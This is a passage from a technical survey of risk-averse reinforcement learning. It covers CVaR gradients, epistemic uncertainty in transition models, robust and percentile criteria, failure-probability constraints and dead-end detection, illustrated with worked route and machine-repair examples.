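Policy gradients for CVaR avoid storing distributions. The agent runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction $\alpha$ and adjusts its policy to improve their average return. At $\alpha = 0.05$ it discards 95 per cent of its data, and *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that this reduces sample efficiency by a factor of $1/\alpha$. Where the designer controls the simulator, the paper proposes sampling dangerous conditions more often and correcting for this with weights.

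The discarded episodes can also be the only informative ones. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes how the gradient can vanish. In the two-route example, an agent that takes the short route on more than about half its trips fails more than 5 per cent of the time, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ every episode it keeps is a failure with a return of 0. These episodes don't show which route is better, so the gradient is zero and the agent never learns to switch. The paper's method mixes in a risk-neutral policy to keep learning going. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), this works mainly when the risk-neutral and cautious choices agree in most states.

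*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode, so the agent also learns from its successes, but it reduces any return above a cap to the cap. Maximising the average capped return is the same as minimising the mean shortfall from the cap. With a cap of 8, the short route averages 7.27 and the long route 7.92, so an agent that starts on the short route has a reason to switch. However, the correct cap is the VaR of the best policy, which the agent does not know in advance. With any cap above 8.71, the short route has the higher average again.

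## Planning when the dynamics are uncertain

A planner can apply a failure penalty, a variance weight or a tail measure only to the returns its model predicts. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, observe that a strategy's actual performance often differs a good deal from what the designer expected, because the model's parameters come from limited data or experience. These errors do not average out, because the planner looks for the policy with the best predicted return, and a policy can look best either because it is good or because the data happen to make it look safer than it is.

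Suppose ten routes each fail on 10 per cent of trips, and the operator has 20 recorded runs of each. A given route has no recorded failures with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so the chance that at least one of the ten has none is about 73 per cent. An operator who treats the recorded frequencies as the true rates will then choose such a route and expect it never to fail. With a hundred routes, this is almost certain. A sequential problem has far more candidates, since 20 states with two actions each allow over a million deterministic policies. A prior that matched the routes' true failure rates would correct the estimate, but the uniform prior only raises it from zero to 1/22, less than half the true rate.

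In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) consider this kind of risk more relevant to reinforcement learning than risk from chance. They give the example of autonomous driving, where they regard the system as nearly deterministic and attribute most of the uncertainty to missing information.

### Counting transitions

When the states are few enough to list, a planner can count how often each next state $i$ followed a given action in a given state. Call this count $n_i$. A Dirichlet prior supplies a starting count $\alpha_i$ for each next state, and the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\alpha_i + n_i$. If $N$ is the sum of these parameters, the probability of moving to state $i$ has

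$$\text{mean } m_i = \frac{\alpha_i + n_i}{N}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{m_i(1-m_i)}{N+1} .$$

For example, a worn machine may keep running, become badly worn or fail within a week. In ten recorded weeks it kept running eight times, became badly worn twice and never failed. With a starting count of 1 for each outcome, the posterior parameters are 9, 3 and 1. The mean failure probability is therefore 1/13, or 0.077, with a standard deviation of 0.071, whereas the recorded frequency of failure is zero.

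The posterior here depends heavily on the prior. If the designer had divided the machine's condition into 100 possible next states, again with a starting count of 1 each, the same ten records would leave 98 states unobserved, and the posterior would give those states 89 per cent of the probability. Most methods also give each state-action pair an independent Dirichlet distribution, so records from one bend in a road don't affect the estimates for the next bend. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) recommends hierarchical priors as more practical, because they generalise among states even when there are far fewer records than states.

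### How uncertainty builds up over time

Uncertainty about one transition affects the value of every state from which the agent might reach it. A planner can estimate this effect by drawing many models from the posterior and evaluating the policy in each. The uncertainty Bellman equation instead propagates the variance of the value back from state to state, as the ordinary Bellman equation does with the mean.

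O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, proved an upper bound of this form. With the time index left out, it is

$$B(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,B(s',a'),$$

where $\bar P$ is the posterior mean of the transition probabilities. The local term $\nu$ covers the uncertainty about a single step:

$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(s,a)\big) + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{\bar P(s' \mid s,a)} .$$

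Here $\mu$ is the mean reward and $Q_{\max}$ is the largest magnitude a value can have. The proof assumes that mean rewards are bounded and that the agent never visits the same state twice in one episode. The solution $B$ is then at least as large as the epistemic variance of the value.

The equation adds variances because adding standard deviations would overestimate the total uncertainty. In an example from O'Donoghue and colleagues, one action leads to a single uncertain reward with variance $\sigma^2$, and another leads to a chain of $H$ independent rewards with variance $\sigma^2/H$ each. After $n$ trials of each action, the estimate of either total has variance $\sigma^2/n$. An agent that adds standard deviations along the chain gets $\sigma\sqrt{H/n}$, which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. A cautious planner that made this mistake would overestimate the standard deviation for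 a well-studied chain of 100 steps by a factor of ten.

To encourage exploration, O'Donoghue and colleagues used an agent that favours actions with uncertain values, which improved on random exploration in 51 of 57 Atari games. A cautious planner can use the same uncertainty estimate as a penalty, but a loose upper bound then makes it avoid actions that are reasonably well understood. For a Dirichlet posterior over $K$ next states, the sum in $\nu$ equals $(K-1)/(N+1)$. On the short route, with one failure in 20 runs, a reward of 10 and $Q_{\max} = 10$, the bound is $100/23 = 4.35$, while the true epistemic variance is 0.36.

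Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found the exact equation. Let $M$ be a model drawn from the posterior, $V_M$ the value function in that model and $\bar V$ the average of $V_M$ over models. Write $\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}$ and $\mathrm{Var}_{\bar P}$ for the mean and variance over the next state $s'$ under the policy and the averaged probabilities $\bar P$. The epistemic variance $U(s)$ satisfies

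$$U(s) = \gamma^2\Big(u(s) + \mathbb{E}_{\bar P}\big[U(s')\big]\Big),$$

$$u(s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\bar P}\big[\bar V(s')\big]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M}[V_M(s')]\big]}_{\text{average aleatoric}} .$$

The first part of $u$ is the variance of the next state's mean value when that state is drawn from the averaged probabilities, which combine chance with lack of knowledge. The second part is the variance due to chance alone, averaged over the models.

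For example, suppose a vehicle must cross two different stretches of road, each with one recorded failure in 20 runs, and earns 10, without discounting, if it gets through both. The failure probabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ have independent Beta(2,20) posteriors. At the start of the second stretch, the mean value is 9.09 and its epistemic variance is 0.36. At the start of the journey, the total part is 6.83 and the average aleatoric part is 6.56, so the local term is 0.27. The later variance contributes $\tfrac{10}{11} \times 0.36 = 0.33$. These two contributions sum to 0.60, which matches the variance of $10(1-\theta_1)(1-\theta_2)$ calculated directly.

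The older bound gives 8.30 for this journey. An intermediate version by Zhou and colleagues, whose local term is the variance across models of the expected next $\bar V$, gives 0.62. This is still too high because uncertainty about the second stretch matters only if the vehicle survives the first. The survival probability multiplies the value, so the variance should shrink by the square of that probability, but averaging over next states shrinks it only by the probability itself. Subtracting the average aleatoric variance corrects for this and can make the local term negative. In a small example from Luis and colleagues with four equally likely models, the local term at the start is −0.6. The true variance is 15.7, compared with 21.3 from Zhou and colleagues' bound.

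The exact equation assumes that the posteriors for different states and actions are independent and that the agent never returns to a state. Luis and colleagues call the second assumption unrestrictive, because adding a clock to the state turns every return visit into a visit to a new state. But the copies of a state then share the same unknown probabilities, which breaks the independence assumption unless the dynamics change with time. If the vehicle crosses the same stretch twice, the true variance is 1.10, but the equation gives only 0.60 because the two crossings count as separate unknowns. For a cautious planner, underestimating the variance is worse than overestimating it.

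Luis and colleagues replace negative local terms with zero, which keeps the result positive and no looser than Zhou and colleagues' bound. The exact equation doesn't save computation in small problems. Estimating its local term requires the value functions of $N$ sampled models, so it involves solving $N+2$ Bellman equations, while taking the variance directly across the samples involves solving $N+1$. In their exploration tests, however, the exact equation worked well with fewer models.

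### Ensembles and penalties for disagreement

A robot that senses joint angles and speeds never sees the same state twice, so a table of transition counts is not useful. Researchers usually train an ensemble of neural networks instead, each from a different random start or on a different resampling of the data. Each network predicts a distribution over next states. The width of that distribution reflects randomness in the dynamics, while disagreement between networks reflects lack of knowledge. To estimate how uncertain a long-run prediction is, the planner must use the same network throughout a simulated episode, because switching networks at every step mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

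The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. In a task where rewards were rare, Luis and colleagues found that larger ensembles did not always help, and they suggest that most members agreed on values near zero. Rare failures could cause the same problem. If the data contain no crashes, every network may predict a safe trip, and their disagreement will then be small where the model's errors are most dangerous.

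The simplest way to act on an ensemble is to subtract a multiple of its disagreement from the predicted reward. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, tested this on Cartpole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained the ensemble on random play after deleting every record in which the pole leaned more than six degrees to one side. The planner scored each candidate sequence of actions by its total reward minus $\beta$ times the variance of the predicted states. Because predictions vary more the further ahead they reach, it divided the variance at each step by the typical variance that many steps ahead. Over three training runs, the agent spent less time in the deleted region, which nobody had marked as dangerous, but also earned less reward.

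*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that penalises uncertainty about the value rather than about the next state. The agent maximises the mean value estimate minus a multiple of the square root of $U$. With neural networks, the local terms in the theory were often around 0.001, too small to train on, so Luis and colleagues instead used the variance of the value estimates across the ensemble, which leads to an upper bound. They tested the agent on 12 recorded datasets from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

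| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPO, published results | 49.4 |
| MOPO, reimplemented by Luis and colleagues | 66.8 |
| Luis and colleagues' method | 70.2 |
| CBOP | 79.3 |

MOPO is an earlier method that subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions. The new method beats MOPO's published results by 21 points but beats the reimplementation of MOPO by only 3, so most of the apparent gain does not come from how the agent measures uncertainty. The version in the table also took the lower of two value estimates from each model. Without this step the average score was 70.4, which suggests that the variance penalty alone was enough. The scores measure reward, not how often the robots fell.

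MOPO's penalty also shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. According to Luis and colleagues, the penalty is the largest *aleatoric* standard deviation that any network predicts. It can discourage an action whose effects are noisy but well known, and fail to discourage one about which the networks make confident but conflicting predictions.

MOReL, a method by Kidambi and colleagues, uses an artificial failure state. As Radic Webster and Flach describe it, the planner treats every action on which the models disagree too much as leading to this terminal state, which carries a heavy penalty. A policy that maximises expected return in this altered MDP then stays where the models agree. The designer must choose the penalty and how much disagreement is too much. If the models' disagreement about the short route were just over that limit after 20 runs, the planner would treat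 the route as certain failure, even though 19 of the 20 vehicles arrived.

Penalties of this kind measure unfamiliarity. A short route with 199 failures in 2,198 runs is very familiar, so it would receive almost no penalty for disagreement, even though it fails about one time in eleven.

### Planning for the worst model

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with a set of plausible models, called an ambiguity set or uncertainty set. The planner chooses the policy whose expected return is highest under the least favourable model in the set:

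$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[G \mid \pi, P\big].$$

This is manageable if an imaginary adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action without regard to its choices elsewhere. Researchers call such a set rectangular. The worst choice at one state then depends only on the values of the next states, and the planner can work backwards as usual:

$$V(s) = \max_a\;\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

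If the choices constrain one another, for instance because the total error over all states is limited, the planner can no longer treat each state separately.

Rectangularity allows the worst case to occur in every state at once. Suppose the set for each stretch of the two-stretch journey includes failure probabilities up to the 95th percentile of the posterior, which is 0.207. The robust value is then $10 \times 0.793^2 = 6.29$. If the two stretches are different and their posteriors are independent, the chance that both failure probabilities are at least this high is only one in 400. If both crossings are of the same stretch, they share one failure probability, and the true value exceeds 6.29 with probability 0.95. The assumption is therefore too cautious unless the errors share a cause.

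### Percentiles and tails over models

A designer can also state the confidence required and leave the set aside. Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest return $y$ that it can promise with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi, M] \ge y\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

This is a value at risk over models. The guarantee applies to the policy's expected return under the true dynamics, so any single episode may still end in failure.

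In the two-route example, the 90th percentile of the short route's failure probability is about 0.173, which gives a return of 8.27. The 99th percentile is about 0.277, which gives 7.23. The long route's return is 7.92 at either level, because the operator knows its failure probability. The operator therefore takes the short route if they require 90 per cent confidence and the long route if they require 99 per cent, with the switch at 95.1 per cent. At the conventional 95 per cent, the short route's return is 7.93, and the difference of 0.01 is too small to be a good basis for choosing it. The data do not determine which percentile the operator should require.

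The criterion does separate the three records that had the same return variance of 8.26:

| Record on the short route | Mean return | Return promised at 90% | Return promised at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure in 9 runs | 9.09 | 7.94 | 6.31 |
| 1 failure in 20 runs | 9.09 | 8.27 | 7.23 |
| 199 failures in 2,198 runs | 9.09 | 9.01 | 8.94 |

With the longest record, the operator takes the short route at either percentile level. The percentile protects against a wrong estimate of the failure probability, but it does not make a known failure probability less acceptable. A designer who wants to avoid the failures themselves still needs to include a penalty for them.

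In Delage and Mannor's example, a planner must decide when to repair a deteriorating machine, given uncertain transition probabilities. The example has become a common test case. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) use it to compare algorithms that plan for several models at once. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) uses a ten-state version in which the operator either keeps running the machine or replaces it. *A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in maintenance* (Shahri Majarshin, 2025) addresses a related problem, building robust MDPs from data on how a component degrades.

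They point out that the records depend on who ran the machine. A careful operator replaces the machine early and so learns little about the last states before failure, while a careless one collects plenty of data there. Under a uniform prior, a state with no records has a 90th-percentile failure probability of 0.9, so a planner using the percentile criterion would also replace the machine early, whether the unrecorded states were dangerous or safe.

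Computing the best percentile policy is NP-hard in general, but Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that efficient solvers exist for uncertain rewards with a normal prior. For uncertain transitions, Delage and Mannor optimise an approximation whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon N^*}$, where $N^*$ reflects the number of recorded transitions. Raising the confidence level from 90 to 99 per cent divides $\varepsilon$ by ten, so keeping the same error bound takes ten times as much data.

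A common alternative is to build a rectangular set that contains the true model with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and solve the robust MDP. The worst-case value is then a valid lower bound at that confidence level, but it is often needlessly low. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that Bayesian credible regions, the obvious choice for these sets, can give sub-optimal policies even when their shape is optimised. One reason is that a credible region must contain the whole vector of probabilities, while the bound concerns only one number computed from it. If the posterior is roughly normal with 100 free probabilities, an ellipsoid that contains the truth with 95 per cent confidence extends 11.2 standard deviations in every direction, whereas a 95 per cent lower limit on a single weighted sum of those probabilities needs only 1.64.

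Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply CVaR to the models instead. They first compute the policy's expected return in each model and then average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of models:

$$C_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_M\Big[\mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi,M]\;\Big|\;\mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi,M] \le \nu_\alpha\Big],$$

where $\nu_\alpha$ is the value at risk over models. For the short route with 20 runs, the worst 10 per cent of models have an average failure probability of 0.219 and an average return of 7.81. The operator therefore takes the long route at $\alpha = 0.1$, whereas the percentile criterion at 90 per cent chose the short one, because CVaR also counts how bad the remaining tenth of the models are.

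Averaging out chance within each model before measuring risk makes a great difference. For the short route, the CVaR at 5 per cent is 0 over individual returns but 7.50 over models. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also define an entropic risk over models. With $\beta = 1$ in the notation used above, the short route scores 8.86 on this measure and 2.4 when the same formula is applied to individual returns.

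For small problems, an approximate form of dynamic programming keeps a separate value function for each model. At every state, the algorithm averages a concave function of the models' action values, chooses the action with the highest average, and updates each model's value function for that action. The test results give little reason to expect a large benefit. On a grid where the agent could fall, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically over about 100 runs, differing slightly in the number of falls. In an option-pricing problem, the agent that used CVaR and the agent with the mildest entropic risk aversion were both overly cautious, while two agents with stronger entropic risk aversion behaved much like an ordinary agent. In theory, stronger risk aversion should make an agent more cautious, so noise in the training may explain part of this result.

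### The charge of excessive caution

Lin and colleagues argue that pessimism inevitably reduces generalisation. Ni and colleagues' example of two slot machines illustrates this loss. A very pessimistic agent may also just copy the policy that produced the data. If the set of plausible models is so wide that every available route always fails in at least one of them, every route has a worst-case return of 0 and the criterion cannot rank them. The same problem occurs with CVaR when its level is too low.

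Much of this is an objection to badly chosen sets. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses several nested sets, each with its own confidence level. The planner considers the least favourable probability distribution over models that respects all the levels. For the short route, an operator might specify that the failure probability is at most 0.173 with 90 per cent confidence and at most 0.277 with 99 per cent confidence. The worst distribution then puts probability 0.9 on 0.173, 0.09 on 0.277 and 0.01 on certain failure. Its mean failure probability is 0.191, which gives a return of 8.09, so the operator takes the short route. Planning for the worst model in the 99 per cent set alone gives a return of 7.23, which rules out the short route.

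The shape of the uncertainty set also matters, as Chenreddy and Delage show for sets of value estimates rather than transition models. A common offline method trains an ensemble of value functions and takes the lowest estimate for each action. This amounts to using a box-shaped set, which can combine low estimates from different members. Suppose one member's estimates for two actions are 10 and 2, and another's are 2 and 10. For a policy that chooses each action half the time, the box gives a worst-case value of 2, although each member gives 6. The convex hull of the members' estimates gives 6. Chenreddy and Delage also test ellipsoids that cover 90 per cent of the estimates and account for how the actions' values vary together.

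The ellipsoids helped most when data were scarce. In a simulated moon landing with 1,000 recorded transitions, the average score rose from 69 with the box to 97 with the ellipsoids, on a scale where 100 is a reference policy trained without risk aversion. In RiverSwim, a small problem where the agent swims against a current, it rose from 47 to 60 with the smallest dataset. In the small problems, the two methods scored almost the same with the largest datasets. On machine replacement with the smallest dataset, the ellipsoid scored 90 and the box 84, but the policies that had produced the data scored 93, so the operator would have done as well or better to keep using those policies.

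Lin and colleagues propose dropping the penalty for uncertainty. Their method, PSPO, trains ten transition models and simulates experience by sampling among them. It averaged 91.2 over 18 datasets from simulated robots, against 65.1 for MOReL and 88.2 for PMDB, which plans against an adversary as in a robust MDP. Lin and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.029 for PSPO's lead over PMDB, which corresponds to a one-sided test; the lead would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. Pessimism in general therefore did not lower scores much on these datasets, though MOReL's version did.

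PSPO also adds caution by penalizing the policy for departing from the behaviour in the data. When Lin and colleagues removed this penalty, scores fell by 5 to 79 per cent on every dataset they reported. The sampling is a concern where failures are possible, because PSPO gives more weight to models consistent with the agent's current value estimates and does not check them against observed transitions when it sets these weights. A model that correctly predicted a crash the agent had not anticipated could therefore lose weight at first. On one robot's medium-quality data, the weights in early training were so uneven that the effective number of models was about 1.3 out of ten.

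More data can make a worst-case planner less cautious, but not a planner that penalises randomness in the return. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* presents even a low guarantee as useful, because it lets the people responsible gather more data or choose another strategy before they deploy the policy. If 80 further runs on the short route brought the record to 5 failures in 100, the return guaranteed at 99 per cent would rise from 7.23 to 8.75, and even an operator who required that level would take the short route. But four of those 80 runs would fail, and if each failure meant a death, the long route might be the better choice even if the short one would have proved safe enough.

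## Limiting the probability of failure

An operator may want to limit deaths directly, instead of choosing a penalty or a variance weight and finding out afterwards how many deaths it allows. To do this, the designer sets the highest acceptable failure probability, $\omega$, and the agent maximises expected return among the policies that stay within it. With $\omega = 0.05$, the short route's failure probability of 1/11 is too high, so the operator takes the long one.

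The main argument for limiting the probability of failure is that people outside the project can understand the limit. A regulator can compare a failure probability of 0.05 with the record of human drivers. The probability also stays the same if the operator counts rewards in cents instead of dollars. With the limit in place, the return can measure only how well the system does its intended task, without a penalty for failure.

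### Failure as a second value function

For Geibel and Wysotzki, the risk of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is its failure probability from that state. With $\Phi$ for the set of failure states, which they call error states,

$$\rho^\pi(s) = P\big(s_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t \mid s_0 = s,\ \pi\big).$$

To learn this like any other value, they add an extra state that follows the end of every episode. Moving there from an error state costs 1, and every other transition costs nothing. Each episode therefore costs either 1 or 0 in total, and the expected total is the risk. If $\bar r_t$ is the cost at step $t$,

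$$\rho^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \bar r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

with no discounting. The agent can learn $\rho^\pi$ from the same transitions as $V^\pi$ and never has to express the two in the same units.

The agent must incur this cost at most once per episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a popular constraint that limits the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states. Suppose one policy enters an unsafe region in 1 per cent of episodes and stays for 20 steps, while another enters an unsafe state for one step in 10 per cent of episodes. Without discounting, the average counts are 0.2 and 0.1, so the second policy has the lower count although it is ten times as likely to reach an unsafe state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can guarantee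 a limit on the probability, but that the two constraints are not equivalent. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes them equivalent by adding a flag to the state, which multiplies every cost and switches from 1 to 0 at the first unsafe visit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses an absorbing state for the same purpose.

The constrained problem is then

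$$\max_\pi \sum_{s \in X'} p(s)\,V^\pi(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho^\pi(s) \le \omega \ \text{ for all } s \in X',$$

where $p(s)$ is the chance of starting in state $s$ and $X'$ is the set of states in which the limit applies. The choice of $X'$ matters a good deal. If it contains only the starting state, a policy with $\omega = 0.05$ may run a risk of 0.5 in a state that it reaches in one episode out of ten. If $X'$ contains every state, the limit protects the agent wherever it happens to be, but a single state with an unavoidable risk above $\omega$ leaves the problem without a solution.

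As with a cap on the variance, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. With $\omega = 0.05$, the operator would get the highest average return by taking the short route on about 49 per cent of trips. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic policies that do not change with time, partly because such policies are easier to predict.

### Searching for the right weight

Their algorithm combines the two value functions with a weight $\xi \ge 0$:

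$$V_\xi^\pi(s) = \xi\,V^\pi(s) - \rho^\pi(s).$$

At $\xi = 0$ the agent ignores reward and learns a policy with the lowest possible risk. If even this policy's risk exceeds $\omega$, the limit is unattainable. Otherwise the algorithm raises $\xi$ in small steps, relearns the policy each time starting from the previous estimates, and stops when the risk in some state of $X'$ rises above $\omega$.

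For a fixed weight, the agent keeps two estimates for each action in each state, $Q$ for the return and $\bar Q$ for the risk. After action $a$ has taken it from $s$ to $s'$, it finds the action $a^*$ with the highest $\xi Q - \bar Q$ in $s'$ and updates both estimates with step size $\eta$:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\big],\\
\bar Q(s,a) &\leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\bar Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\bar r + \bar Q(s',a^*)\big].
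\end{aligned}$$

In the two-route example, the agent switches from the long route to the short one at $\xi \approx 0.069$. This is 1/14.5, the inverse of the break-even penalty, because dividing $V_\xi$ by $\xi$ gives $V - \rho/\xi$, so $1/\xi$ acts as the penalty. The algorithm thus automatically searches for a penalty that gives an acceptable failure probability.

The algorithm can also miss the best policy within the risk limit, a weakness it shares with penalties. Suppose a third route earns 8.5 and fails with probability 0.04, for an expected return of 8.16. With $\omega = 0.05$, this is the best single route, since it respects the limit and earns more than the long route's 7.92. But no weight $\xi$ makes the algorithm choose it, because it beats the long route only if $\xi$ is above 0.125 and the short one only if $\xi$ is below 0.055. The algorithm therefore switches directly from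 the long route to the short one, which is too dangerous, and so returns the long one. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that their method generally gives a feasible policy rather than the best one.

They tested it on a 6 by 6 grid in which the 11 cells along two adjoining edges are error states. One goal is next to these cells and the other is in the far corner. Reaching a goal earns 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and a move takes the agent in one of the three other directions with probability 0.21. The limit of 0.13 applied to all 25 cells outside the error region.

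| Policy | Mean value | Cells above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value | 0.46 | 2 |
| Minimum risk | 0.442 | 0 |
| Weighting algorithm, stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ | not given | 0 |

The minimum-risk policy loses value because the agent sometimes walks to the distant goal when the near goal is closer to danger. The algorithm found a policy between this one and the policy that maximizes value. Since the safest policy gave up only 4 per cent of the attainable value, the grid experiment shows that the search works, but not how well it balances reward and risk when safety requires a large loss of value. Geibel and Wysotzki also applied the algorithm to a tank that feeds a distillation column.

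### Discounting the risk

On the grid, the agent discounted rewards but not risk. Measured from the start of an episode, a reward therefore counts for less the later it comes, while later risk still counts in full. As a result, the best policy for the weighted objective may grow more cautious as the episode goes on. A policy that does not depend on time cannot change its caution in this way, and the learning algorithm may switch back and forth between policies without settling.

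Discounting both quantities at the same rate removes the problem. In a finite MDP with a fixed weight, the algorithm then converges, and its objective has the same optimal deterministic policies as the original reward with a penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state. This equivalence also holds when neither quantity is discounted.

The discounted risk underestimates the probability of failure, however, because a failure at step $t$ counts only as $\gamma^t$. The machine that was working, worn or failed in the variance example is certain to fail eventually, so its true risk is 1. Its discounted risk from the working state is 0.13 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.64 at $\gamma = 0.99$. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) interprets the discounted risk as the probability of failing before the episode ends for unrelated reasons, if each step has a chance of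 $1-\gamma$ of ending it that way. The figure of 0.13 is thus the machine's chance of failing within a random period that lasts ten steps on average.

Comparing a discounted risk with $\omega$ therefore enforces a weaker limit than the one stated. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk but checking the undiscounted risk against the limit. On the grid, this produced the same policy as before. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds a compensation factor to the discounted equation to correct its estimate of the probability of reaching a goal safely.

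### Dead-end discovery

The risk $\rho^\pi$ depends on the policy, so an action can look dangerous merely because the policy chooses badly afterwards. Fatemi and colleagues instead measure how dangerous a treatment is if all later treatments are the best available. They construct two undiscounted copies of the patient's MDP. The only reward in the first copy is $-1$ for death, and the only reward in the second is $+1$ for recovery. The optimal action values are $Q_D$ in the first copy and $Q_R$ in the second.

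For a treatment $a$ in state $s$, let $P_D$ be the probability that the next state is a dead end and $F_D$ the probability of immediate death. Let $M_D$ be the probability that the patient avoids both at this step but dies later despite the best treatment. The Bellman equation gives

$$-Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D .$$

So $-Q_D$ is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment $a$, and $1+Q_D$ is the highest achievable probability of avoiding death. A state is a dead end exactly when $Q_D = -1$ for every treatment.

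Fatemi and colleagues then limit how often a policy may choose a dangerous treatment. If a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability at least $\lambda$, a secure policy chooses it with probability at most $1-\lambda$. A treatment with an 80 per cent chance of doing so gets at most 20 per cent of the choices. Nobody has to know $\lambda$ to apply this rule, because it is enough that

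$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

The proof takes one line. Since $M_D$ cannot be negative, $-Q_D \ge P_D + F_D \ge \lambda$, and therefore $1 + Q_D \le 1-\lambda$.

The condition is weaker than it may sound, because it limits how often a policy chooses a treatment, not how many patients die. Suppose treatment A leads to a dead end with probability 0.8 and treatment B always cures the patient. A policy may choose A 20 per cent of the time, and 16 per cent of its patients will then die although B would have cured them. Now suppose that A and B are the only treatments and each leads to a dead end with probability 0.8. A policy may choose each with probability at most 0.2, but the two probabilities must add up to one, so no policy satisfies the condition. The rule works better as a way to narrow the options a doctor considers, which is how Fatemi and colleagues intend it.

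A major advantage of this method is that it needs less learning than a search for the best treatment. Its guarantee holds despite errors in $Q_D$ as long as the values in dead ends are right, no other estimate is higher than the value implied by the states that follow, and no estimate is positive. The values in dead ends are comparatively easy to learn because they depend only on death and on other dead ends. If they are $-(1-\varepsilon)$ instead of $-1$, the limit weakens to $1-(1-\varepsilon)\lambda$, which for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.8$ means 28 per cent instead of 20. Neural networks tend to overestimate values, which can break the second requirement and make a treatment look safer than it is.

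For this reason, Fatemi and colleagues raise an alarm only when $Q_D$ and $Q_R$ both fall below their thresholds. The second check would be redundant if the values were exact, but two separately trained networks are less likely to make the same mistake. On the Life-Gate grid, thresholds of $-0.7$ for $Q_D$ and $0.7$ for $Q_R$ correctly separated most states before the values had fully converged.

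### Warning earlier

By the time $Q_D$ approaches $-1$, it may be too late to help. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate the whole distribution of the return in each copy of the MDP and use its CVaR in place of its mean. The CVaR is never above the mean, so

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z_D(s,a)\big)$$

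is at least as strict as the original condition, where $Z_D$ is the random return whose mean is $Q_D$. The designer can make the warnings earlier by lowering $\alpha$, at the price of more false alarms. Training also includes a penalty that lowers the estimated values of treatments missing from the data.

Killian and colleagues ran two deliberately bad policies 10,000 times on Life-Gate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new method raised the alarm three steps earlier on average than the old one, and before the agent entered the region of dead ends.

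The new method's earlier warnings may not come from modelling the distribution of returns. Without discounting, the return is $-1$ if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so for a probability of death $p$ the exact CVaR is $-\min(1, p/\alpha)$, which is the same probability on another scale. With exact estimates, the experiment's thresholds of $-0.5$ for the new method and $-0.15$ for the old one would trigger warnings at a 5 per cent and a 15 per cent chance of death, respectively. A designer could therefore get the same early warning by moving the old threshold to $-0.05$. Any real advantage must come from how the networks learn, and in a test on hospital records, adding only the penalty for missing treatments to the old method produced most of the gain.

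The exact formula also shows that, at $\alpha = 0.1$, the stricter condition forbids every treatment with at least a 10 per cent chance of death, which for a very sick patient may be all of them.

### Estimates that gate actions

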